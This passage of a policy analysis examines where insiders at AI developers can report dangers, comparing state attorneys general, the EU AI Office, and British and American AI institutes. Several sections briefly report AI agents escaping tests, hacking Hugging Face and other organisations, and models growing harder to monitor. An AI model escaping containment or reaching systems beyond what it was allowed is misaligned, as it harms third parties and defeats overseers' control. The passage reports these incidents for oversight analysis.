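Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the lowest that counts as large. Releasing a dangerous model isn't one of the listed violations, so LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene in a case like the tester's.

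The gap widens if a company writes a weaker framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and its European counterpart. The coalition considers it a watered-down version of the company's Preparedness Framework. For example, the new framework largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, and under it OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older document commits the company to working with outside testers. If only the newer document counts under SB 53, the Attorney General has less to enforce.

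The release itself could create a violation, however. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the summary calls the biological weapons finding "minor" and the raw results show otherwise, the company may have made a misleading statement. It would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An earlier internal report from the tester would weaken that defence, which is another reason to send one.

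By then the model would be public, so the Attorney General's best opportunity to act is before any violation. The office could write to the company to say that it has questions about the test, ask the company to preserve the records, and point out that the published summary must be accurate. The letter wouldn't be an order, but a general counsel would probably want to see the raw results before approving the summary. The company would also learn from the letter that somebody had talked, so if only five people saw those results, the office should ask about all the safety tests rather than just this one.

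A more aggressive option is to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General could argue that it is unfair to release a model after playing down a weapons test. But the office would have to persuade a judge within days, with difficult technical evidence and no obvious precedent.

The Attorney General's role shrank as SB 53 went through the Legislature. According to a legislative analysis, an earlier version would have had the Attorney General run the system for companies' incident reports and allowed the office to update the definition of a large developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later recorded that lawmakers had responded to opponents' concerns by removing the power to update the definition. The final act sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services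 instead. Neither change took away a power to stop releases, but running the incident system would have given the Attorney General's office a reason to hire people who understand the models.

One argument for leaving the gap open is that a power to block lawful products based on one employee's judgement would give an elected lawyer a great deal of discretion. Another is that reports about lawful dangers can still show legislators where the law is too weak. Neither argument helps when a release is ten days away. A narrower power would be easier to defend, such as allowing the Attorney General to require that a company's board see specified test results before it approves a launch.

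### New York asks AI workers to come forward

On 17 September 2026, the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James was "actively soliciting whistleblower complaints", according to *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026). James asked anyone with inside knowledge to report unsafe or illegal conduct in the development of AI products, in an alert described in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026). The alert doesn't name any company. Workers can report confidentially and anonymously through the whistleblower portal on the office's website. This is a clearer offer of anonymity than the California statute contains, but an anonymous reporter should check whether the portal lets officials send follow-up questions.

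The alert names three laws:

- The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety measures and, as the law firm Orrick (2026) explains, to report incidents of critical harm to the state within 72 hours of discovering them. SB 53 normally allows 15 days.
- The SHIELD Act requires companies to take reasonable steps to protect data.
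- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. It is an interesting choice two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though it generally applies to intentional access, and a prosecutor would have to show more than that a company's model did the hacking.

The alert invites reports of unsafe practices, but these laws mostly let the Attorney General take enforcement action only when a company breaks a rule. New York therefore has much the same gap as California.

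The invitation also fits badly with the internal-first rule in New York's own whistleblower law. Someone who follows the alert and goes straight to the portal could be unprotected if the employer identifies them. SB 53 presumably doesn't cover the California tester's report to another state's attorney general, so the tester should report to the California office and let it share the report with New York.

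On 17 November James announced a unit to handle this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to investigations across the office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, who heads the unit, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit's stated priorities are consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, so a report about biological weapons could still be outside its staff's experience.

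### What California and Delaware gained over OpenAI

Attorneys general have more influence over OpenAI than over its competitors because OpenAI began as a charity. It was founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

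When OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company free of the nonprofit's control, it therefore had to deal with the attorneys general of both Delaware and California. Delaware's Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024, and she and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025, in return for 20 concessions, they agreed not to object to a new structure in which the nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Several of the concessions could help an attorney general who receives a report from inside OpenAI.

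| What OpenAI agreed | How it could help with a report | Position in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Directors may consider only the mission, not profit, in safety and security decisions | A release approved for commercial reasons may breach the agreement | "Potentially noncompliant", given the Hugging Face breach and other incidents |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds | Officials can contact people with the power to stop a launch | The committee had formally requested delays twice |
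| Senior staff will meet California's Attorney General's office quarterly, and more often as needed | Officials can ask about a report without first opening a case | Nothing public about the meetings |
| The company will give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The committee could check a claim for itself | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| A second director will sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year | A committee member or colleague with less stake in the launch could hear the concern | Nobody named, with about a month left |

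If the tester worked at OpenAI, these terms would largely close the gap in SB 53. The committee can halt a release even if no law has been broken and no framework breached, so a vague framework wouldn't stop it. Bonta's office could request an urgent meeting and ask the company the tester's question about the raw results. If directors had knowingly put the launch date ahead of safety, the office could argue that they had broken the agreement.

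The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) doesn't mention reports from employees, though, and it doesn't let the Attorney General directly halt a release. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of a change of control or a change to its mission, but not of a new model. The Attorney General can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review transactions that require this notice, so the nonprofit wouldn't have to pay under this clause for a biologist to read the tester's results. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

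The evidence on how the agreements work in practice is mixed. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for two delays, that its requests for more information had caused others, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee evidently has real power, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

The Hugging Face breach is less encouraging. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later and disclosed the attack on 21 July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain isn't a neutral judge, because it thinks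 the restructuring was a major loss for the public. But it marks several commitments as met, and its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

An insider's report could add most here, because officials at a quarterly meeting hear the company's own account. Employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring months before the breach. A tip from them could have given Bonta's office a reason to ask whether the committee knew. Without one, officials would have had to guess what to ask.

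An attorney general can't use the same approach with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. None of them grew out of a charity that still controls it, so there is no similar agreement to invoke.

### Can an elected lawyer judge a frontier model?

Elections give attorneys general a reason to act. Benesch argues that AI's political prominence pushes them to be proactive even where legal standards are unsettled, citing a criminal investigation that Florida's attorney general opened in April 2026. But elections also encourage them to focus on harms that voters can see. The AI task force that North Carolina's and Utah's attorneys general launched in 2025 focuses particularly on child safety, according to Regulatory Oversight's *North Carolina and Utah AGs Launch AI Task Force* (2025). A confidential warning about a weapons test gives an attorney general nothing to announce, and the public won't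 know if the office prevents a disaster. An ambitious attorney general might also be tempted to publicise a case before the facts are clear, at some risk to the whistleblower.

The lack of technical staff is a more immediate problem. LawAI wants California's Attorney General to have access to specialists who can assess catastrophic AI risks. Attorneys general already hire outside help for difficult cases. Jennings retained independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine OpenAI's plans, but that review lasted more than a year and concerned corporate structure, which lawyers and bankers understand. For the tester's report, California would need a biologist and an AI evaluator already under contract, with permission to handle dangerous information. Otherwise it could spend most of the remaining eight days finding them.

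The task force might help introduce an attorney general's office to experts, but technology companies also take part in it. An office that consulted them about a confidential report would have to be careful not to reveal which company the report came from.

Unlike federal officials, state attorneys general don't answer to the president, so they can act on a report about an AI model even if the White House wants the model released quickly. California's attorney general also has the advantage of courts and investigators near the headquarters and staff of many AI companies.

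The federal government may try to stop state attorneys general from enforcing AI laws. President Trump's 2025 executive order can't repeal state statutes, though StateScoop describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. It relies largely on lawsuits by the US Attorney General and on conditions attached to federal money. Because the Department of Justice would bring those lawsuits, it is an awkward place to report a breach of SB 53. New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act.

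Congress could do more damage to state law but has not yet done so. In 2025, attorneys general helped remove a ban on state AI enforcement from a large budget bill, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. That November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose another attempt at a ban, according to Morristown Minute's *36 AGs Warn Congress Against Ban State AI Protections*. The latest proposal to override state laws, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in mid-November 2026.

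SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a broad enough federal act could remove both the tester's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law and the Attorney General's power to seek penalties. California's general whistleblower law would be more likely to survive because it covers every industry. The agreements with OpenAI would also be more likely to survive because they rest on charity law rather than AI regulation. OpenAI's employees would then still have a state official with some authority over their company, while a tester at any other developer would have to find a violation of an older law.

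## Should a technical AI body receive reports instead?

Whoever receives the tester's external report has about eight days to decide whether "minor" fairly described a biological weapons test. A lawyer in an attorney general's office would first have to find someone who could judge that. The main reason to send reports to a government body that tests AI models every week is that it might already employ such a person.

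The EU's AI Office, which opened its Whistleblower Tool in late November 2025, is the only technical body known so far to run a channel for AI insiders. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested the most powerful models, but neither appears to have a whistleblower channel or any legal power over the companies that make them.

### How the AI Office's inbox works

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), or to certain AI systems that the Office supervises directly. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. An outside evaluator whom a company hires to test a model should therefore qualify, although SB 53 would not protect them in California.

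According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, people can use the whistleblower tool to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, including its rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The AI Office also welcomes reports of other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, so the tester could use the tool without first working out which article the company had broken.

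Legal protection covers less than that invitation does, so a tester who wants protection should still report the misleading summary as a suspected breach of the AI Act's rules on assessing serious risks.

A reporter can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission says reporters can use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their name. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. They also advise people on whether the Office is the right recipient, and refer reports outside its remit to national authorities.

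The three staff will probably need colleagues' help to understand a report like the tester's. If they show the raw results to a biologist, the details could point to the tester even without a name. The tester could ask through the inbox how the Office treats such details, and wait for an answer before sending the results.

The published timetable is too slow for this case. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the report. If the tester files on day two, the confirmation could arrive the day after the release, and the decision on competence more than a week later. These are outer limits, so an urgent report might get a faster reply.

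AIWI's survey suggests why some insiders wanted a channel like this. One person at a leading AI company wanted to feel "certain that sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate". Another thought a dedicated channel would make whistleblowing routine, with standard procedures to support it. Both wanted to know that they were allowed to speak, which is a simpler thing to ask for than technical expertise. But these are two comments that AIWI chose to publish, and AIWI had advised the Commission on the channel's policies.

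### Reporting to Brussels from California

The AI Office accepts reports from outside the EU. It supervises models on the European market wherever their developers are based, so an employee in San Francisco may know more about a breach than anyone in Europe.

However, the Office can't protect that employee from dismissal. AIWI says the Directive protects people whose contracts fall under EU law. The AI Office isn't on SB 53's list of recipients, and the tester would need to ask a lawyer whether a foreign body counts as a government agency under California's older whistleblower statute.

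The federal immunity from trade secrets claims covers only disclosures to lawyers and to "a Federal, State, or local government official", according to the statutory text that LawAI quotes. On its face, that wording excludes an official in Brussels, so a Californian who uploads test records to the tool could also face a trade secrets claim, even if the company has broken European law.

AIWI suggests that some American insiders might gain protection by also reporting to the SEC, if their information shows that the company misled its shareholders. That takes a separate procedure and a lawyer. It would be simpler for the tester to report to California's Attorney General, since SB 53 would protect that report, and to send the Office in Brussels an anonymous account with no documents. The Office would then at least know what to ask for.

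### What changed on 2 August 2026

For its first eight months, the tool gave Europeans little legal protection either. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that users had "no legal protection against retaliation" if they broke non-disclosure agreements to report violations of the AI Act. Some reports already qualified for protection under EU rules on product safety, consumer protection or privacy. AIWI argued that the AI Act was itself a product safety law and that the Directive therefore covered it from the start, but an employee would have taken a real risk by relying on that argument.

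Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has expressly covered reports about the AI Act. It protects people who report to an EU body in the same way as people who report to a national authority, so a tester with a European contract can now report to an EU body with technical expertise and still be legally protected.

The Commission also gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models that day. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists them. The AI Office can now:

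- request information from a provider
- request access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require measures to reduce a risk
- request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with providers how they assess and reduce risks. It may use these formal powers if the dialogues aren't enough. A dialogue could suit the tester quite well, because officials could ask to see the raw results of several safety tests without explaining why, but it would be even more useful to a company that wants to stall.

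The Office is also short of staff. It had 145 in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most powerful models, so the Office can't easily fix the shortage by hiring.

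### Has the tool led to anything?

A year after the launch, the Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many concerned general-purpose models or what it did about them.

The AI Office has been active, though. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, it sent its first formal information requests to model providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing their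 replies.

None of this is evidence that the tool works, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents themselves and the Commission didn't need an insider to learn of them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission later asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is more suggestive because employees would know more about the problem than almost anyone, but the press had already covered it by then.

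The tool may also be working out of public view, because an official who acts on a confidential tip has good reason to hide that the tip prompted the action, for instance by sending the same question to several companies. The Commission could publish an annual count without exposing anyone, provided the numbers weren't tiny.

The possible investigations have also drawn attention to a weakness in the AI Act, which exempts research activities. Some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents that occurred during testing, although Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The tester's report would raise a similar dispute, since the company hasn't released the model yet. A company that accepted the Office's authority might answer questions before release, but one that contested it could probably release the model first.

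### Two similar forms that require a name

The AI Office has two other channels, and an insider who picked the wrong one could give away their identity for nothing.

| | Whistleblower Tool | Complaints Tool | Channel for downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to a provider, or to an AI system the Office supervises | Any person or organisation | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model |
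| Subject | Suspected breaches of the AI Act and other serious dangers | AI systems that the Office supervises directly | A model provider's duties under the AI Act |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No |
| How to send it | Form with a secure inbox | Web form | Signed form sent by email |

The European Commission excludes Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act from the Complaints Tool. Those articles set out the duties of general-purpose model providers, including the duty to assess serious risks, so the tester's concern would be out of scope even if they were willing to sign a complaint.

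People who complain also give up more control over their information. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that, under the downstream channel's privacy statement, the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a file. A company that is the subject of a complaint can get access to the file to defend itself. Those terms don't apply to whistleblower reports, but the tester should ask whether a document they upload could later end up in a case file the company is entitled to read.

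None of the three channels works for an independent researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model. The Whistleblower Tool requires a professional link to the developer, the Complaints Tool doesn't cover the developer's duties for the model, and the third channel is only for companies that build on the model. Independent researchers can still write to the AI Office, but without the secure inbox or the promises that come with it.

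### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK founded its institute in November 2023 as a research body within a government department. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with attracting strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. If the institute had tested the same model as the tester, its scientists could compare the report with their own results. They might also learn that the company had shown them the misleading summary.

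But the institute can't compel a company to share a model, and the voluntary agreements it relies on guarantee little. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

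British whistleblowing law covers a wider range of concerns than most American law. It can protect workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. But the easiest way to qualify for protection when reporting outside the company is to go to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body on an official list. The institute does not appear to be on that list, so an employee at a London AI company who told it about a dangerous model would probably have to meet much the same conditions as someone who went to a newspaper.

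Parliament may change the institute's position. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons report from November, lists gaps in British AI policy that include no statutory access to models, no power to stop them and weak protection for whistleblowers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in its cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies are based. Powers like these would make the institute a much stronger recipient of reports.

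### The American center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary arrangements with companies. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The center is poorly equipped to handle reports from whistleblowers. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired and dismissed a director within days in April, the next director resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

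Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it money and attention. If the White House wants American models released quickly, the tester's warning about a release would go to people who answer informally to supporters of that release.

SB 53 may still protect the tester for writing to the center. The Act covers reports to "a federal authority", which describes an office of the Commerce Department fairly well, although a company could argue that a body with no power over it isn't an authority. The pending federal bill lists regulators and law enforcement agencies as recipients. The center is neither, so Congress would have to name it to remove doubt about whether reports to it are protected. Even with legal protection, the tester would have no hotline, no inbox and no promise about how the center would handle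 the report.

### Lawyers and scientists on five tests

| | California Attorney General | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it understand the report? | Only with outside experts | Probably, with a small safety team | Yes | Yes in principle, but with few resources |
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can it stop a release? | Not clearly, if no law has been broken | In the EU, if the AI Act applies | No | No |
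| Can it keep the secret? | Limited guarantee for hotline calls | Strong written policy, no public track record | Used to companies' secrets, but no known policy for whistleblowers | No known policy for whistleblowers |
| Is it independent of the company? | Yes | Mostly | Depends on companies for access | Depends on companies for access |

The AI Office does best, mainly because it combines scientists with legal powers. Its advantage is smaller when a model is due for release in ten days. In that time, the Office would have to understand the report, hear from the company and make a decision that could survive a legal challenge, and it could block the release only in Europe. The company might delay the release everywhere to avoid the embarrassment, or launch in the United States first.

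California's Attorney General could force the company to hand over the test logs but might then struggle to interpret them. The two institutes have nearly the opposite problem. The British one could interpret the logs in a day, but it can get them only if the company agrees or the tester copies them, and copying them is the riskiest thing the tester could do.

The recipients are harder to compare on secrecy. Staff at the institutes routinely handle companies' confidential results and dangerous information about weapons, so they are probably better equipped than a state hotline to store the tester's evidence. Protecting the tester's identity is a different skill, and an evaluator who talks to the company's safety team every week could reveal the tester by asking one unusually well-informed question. Attorneys general have long investigated companies without naming their informants, and the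 AI Office has at least written down what its staff may share.

A body that is independent of the company can still face political pressure. Soares recounts that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in a separate case, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. The AI Office may hesitate to restrict an American model on the word of one anonymous employee. A state attorney general faces different pressures, including from voters, but doesn't have to worry about starting a trade dispute.

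### Would taking reports cost an institute its access?

An institute that tests models at companies' invitation has a clear reason not to accept reports against those companies. Companies currently let evaluators see unreleased models and talk to the people who built them. If those evaluators could also open a case against a company, its lawyers might want to attend every meeting, and its engineers might stop volunteering their concerns. The company could also stop cooperating altogether. Losing early access to every new model would be a large loss in exchange for a few reports a year, especially if those reports could go elsewhere.

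The AI Office has held technical discussions with providers while running the Whistleblower Tool, and no provider is known to have withdrawn because of the tool. But companies can't easily stop dealing with the AI Office, which now has the power to demand information and fine them, so its experience is weak evidence of how they would treat a body they are free to ignore.

A better reply is that refusing reports hasn't secured the institutes' access either. The British institute had no whistleblower channel in September 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld their models from it anyway because the White House asked them to. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If it can lose access for diplomatic reasons, protecting that access is a weaker argument for turning insiders away.

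Voluntary testing also depends on companies telling evaluators the truth. An institute that refuses reports protects its relationship with the company but may keep publishing or relying on results that an employee knows are misleading. At a minimum, its staff need to know what to do when an engineer privately raises a concern during a test.

Still, the worry is reasonable as long as access remains voluntary. An institute could reduce the risk by withholding whistleblowers' names from its evaluators, or by having another agency receive the reports. A statutory right of access would reduce it further, because a company could no longer punish the institute by shutting it out.

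### Pairing the two kinds of body

A state could combine legal powers with scientific expertise by bringing scientists into its attorney general's office, along the lines of New York's new AI unit. Keeping the report in one place helps keep it secret. However, the state would have to compete with AI companies for specialists and find enough work for them between urgent cases.

Alternatively, the attorney general could receive the report and an institute could assess the evidence. In the tester's case, California's Attorney General could withhold the tester's name, demand the logs from the company and send only the technical material to experts at the federal center. SB 53 already lets the Attorney General share covered employees' reports with the federal government. The company would have less reason to blame the center, which would be advising on documents the state had obtained. The drawback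 is that the White House might hear about the case at a time when the federal government is trying to weaken state AI laws.

The European model puts both functions in one organisation. This avoids arguments between agencies, but it works only if the Office can check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, two other groups and several supporters point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest largely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results. The tester is disputing a claim of this kind. Without that capacity, the Office could receive the report through its Whistleblower Tool but could only compare the employee's word with the company's.

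In 2025, LawAI proposed a formal reporting process and pointed to railway and road transport, where Congress has told a suitable agency to set one up. For AI, it wanted an agency with experience of handling security information safely. LawAI thought that if the Trump administration kept the Biden administration's reporting requirements for frontier developers, the natural choice would be the agency that collected those reports, which at the time was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

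The Bureau is used to handling confidential business information and has its own investigators, which gives it an advantage over the center in the same department. But it mainly controls exports of sensitive technology, so it's unclear whether it could stop a company from releasing a model to American customers. LawAI's condition also hasn't been met. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirements in January 2025, and the Bureau does not appear to have adopted a replacement. Without regular reports from developers, it has less background for understanding an insider's warning.

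LawAI also notes that companies might worry less about trade secrets if a government channel were the only legally protected one. In return, lawmakers could protect reports of any substantial and specific danger, a much lower threshold than SB 53's. That might be a good trade if the agency were dependable, but employees would have no other protected channel if it became less so. If Congress had made the American center the only protected recipient in 2025, the tester would now have to rely on an office with no permanent head and an informal line to the White House.

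## How should a report reach the right agency when several share authority?

One problem at an AI company can break several laws that different agencies enforce, and part of it may break no law at all. Suppose the tester, while drafting the report on the weapons test, learns two more things. In a recent funding round, the company told investors that the new model had passed all its safety tests. Someone has also stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it on suitable computers. The company has told nobody outside about the theft.

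The theft is now the most urgent part. Whoever has the weights can probably remove the safeguards, and postponing the release won't stop them. But an official who opens a long complaint about a misleading summary might not notice a theft described on page four.

### Who could act on each part

No American agency could deal with the whole story. The table adds some problems that could easily accompany it.

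| Problem | Who could act | What they could do | Main protection for the tester's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understated weapons test | California's Attorney General | Demand records; sue if the company breaks SB 53 | SB 53 |
| False statement to investors | SEC | Investigate and sue for fraud | Dodd-Frank Act; § 1102.5 |
| Stolen weights | FBI | Investigate the theft | Probably § 1102.5 |
| Controlled technology sent abroad without a licence | Bureau of Industry and Security | Penalise the company | § 1102.5 |
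| False safety claims to customers | Federal Trade Commission | Sue for deception | § 1102.5 |
| Unsafe car that runs on the model | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Investigate and order a recall | § 1102.5; possibly a federal law for the car industry |

Most of this protection comes from § 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, quotes it. The reported information must disclose a violation of the law, but the statute doesn't say the employer must have committed it. On that reading, the statute covers a report to the FBI about a thief from outside the company.

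A whistleblower could also report the theft to the Attorney General as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists a developer's "storage" of a model among the activities that can create such a risk. Keeping a model that helps with biological weapons on poorly defended servers might therefore qualify, even if the company broke no rule.

SB 53 also protects reports to "a federal authority", a term it doesn't define. LawAI reads the term broadly, though it may not include members of Congress. The tester could send the weapons results to the SEC and still be protected, but securities lawyers would then have to evaluate a biology experiment.

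Regulators of products such as cars and medical devices can act once somebody builds a model into one of those products, but not on a general-purpose model that is only potentially dangerous. A developer whose model steers cars might count as a supplier under the car industry's whistleblower law, while one that sells a general chatbot probably wouldn't.

The tester's lawyer could write separately to the Attorney General, the SEC and the FBI, and tell each agency only what it needs. The FBI would then learn of the theft on the first day, and the test details would be kept from people who can't use them. But three agencies may then question the same few colleagues, and each may assume that another is handling the weapons test. The lawyer could reduce that risk by adding a line to each letter saying who else has been told, and about what.

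### California's separate inboxes

In California, companies report critical AI safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, while covered employees report catastrophic risks to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

The Office of Emergency Services runs its portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, both developers and members of the public can use it confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The portal is a poor fit for the tester's warning about the weapons test because the office asks users for the date of an incident, and there hasn't been one.

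Lawmakers narrowed what counts as an incident shortly before SB 53 passed. They limited certain categories to events that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. As a result, the company has to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers doesn't help, because it applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. (Companies must send those urgent reports to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, and not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services.)

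Europe is stricter on this point. Kodama and Chen explain that developers who have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. The AI Office could therefore learn of a theft that the company never reports to California officials.

SB 53 uses a broader definition of an incident to decide which employees it covers than to decide what companies must report. The broader definition includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage, so LawAI thinks the law could cover anyone who works on information security. A security engineer may therefore gain the right to report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General by working to prevent thefts that the company doesn't have to report.

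The split could also separate two documents that officials should compare. Large developers regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If the tester's company already uses the new model internally, its latest summary might describe the weapons finding as "minor". The Attorney General would have the tester's account of the raw results.

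Neither the California Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services has to share what it has with the other. The California Legislature allowed both to share incident reports and covered employees' reports, but didn't extend that permission to the internal-use summaries. It also told the Office of Emergency Services to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Attorney General could still demand the underlying assessment from the company, but only if someone in the Attorney General's office knew it existed. LawAI urges the two offices to work closely together, which they could start doing without a new law.

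A third body, the California Department of Technology, could add to the confusion because it collects public comments on the Act through an online form. The form warns people not to include confidential information. The department directs anyone reporting an incident to the Cybersecurity Integration Center, but an employee reporting a danger when no incident has occurred needs the Attorney General instead.

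### New York's new office

New York has a similar split. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to receive developers' reports.

The original RAISE Act bill gave the Attorney General a larger role. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the new office will now receive developers' safety documents instead of the Attorney General. The original bill would also have banned firing employees who flag risks. The final text has no section on employees' reports, so employees' main route is the Attorney General's whistleblower portal.

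The link between the two offices is a little stronger in New York than in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The Attorney General can then sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the office can still decide not to send them, and the Act doesn't require the Attorney General to share an employee's report with the office.

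Two other provisions could help an investigator. Large developers must pay the office's costs, which should make it easier for the office to hire technical staff. Each developer must also name three contacts to answer the office's questions.

California and New York may both let developers meet their state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. New York would require developers who do so to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California's Act has no such requirement, so California officials could stop receiving incident reports directly.

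### Retaliation and danger go to different places

Employees can easily confuse a report of a danger with a complaint that their employer punished them for reporting it. Under many federal whistleblower laws, retaliation complaints go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. OSHA (2021) says it enforces more than 20 such laws, in fields including aviation, food, nuclear power, motor vehicles and securities. For nearly all of them, another agency handles the underlying danger or violation, according to OSHA's *Partner Agencies* page. The Labor Department might help the tester get a job back, but it has no power over the model.

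No federal whistleblower law covers AI workers as such, but some official guidance could lead them to think otherwise. OSHA tells people in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, that it "may enforce a statute that could protect your report", which is true for some workers in those sectors.

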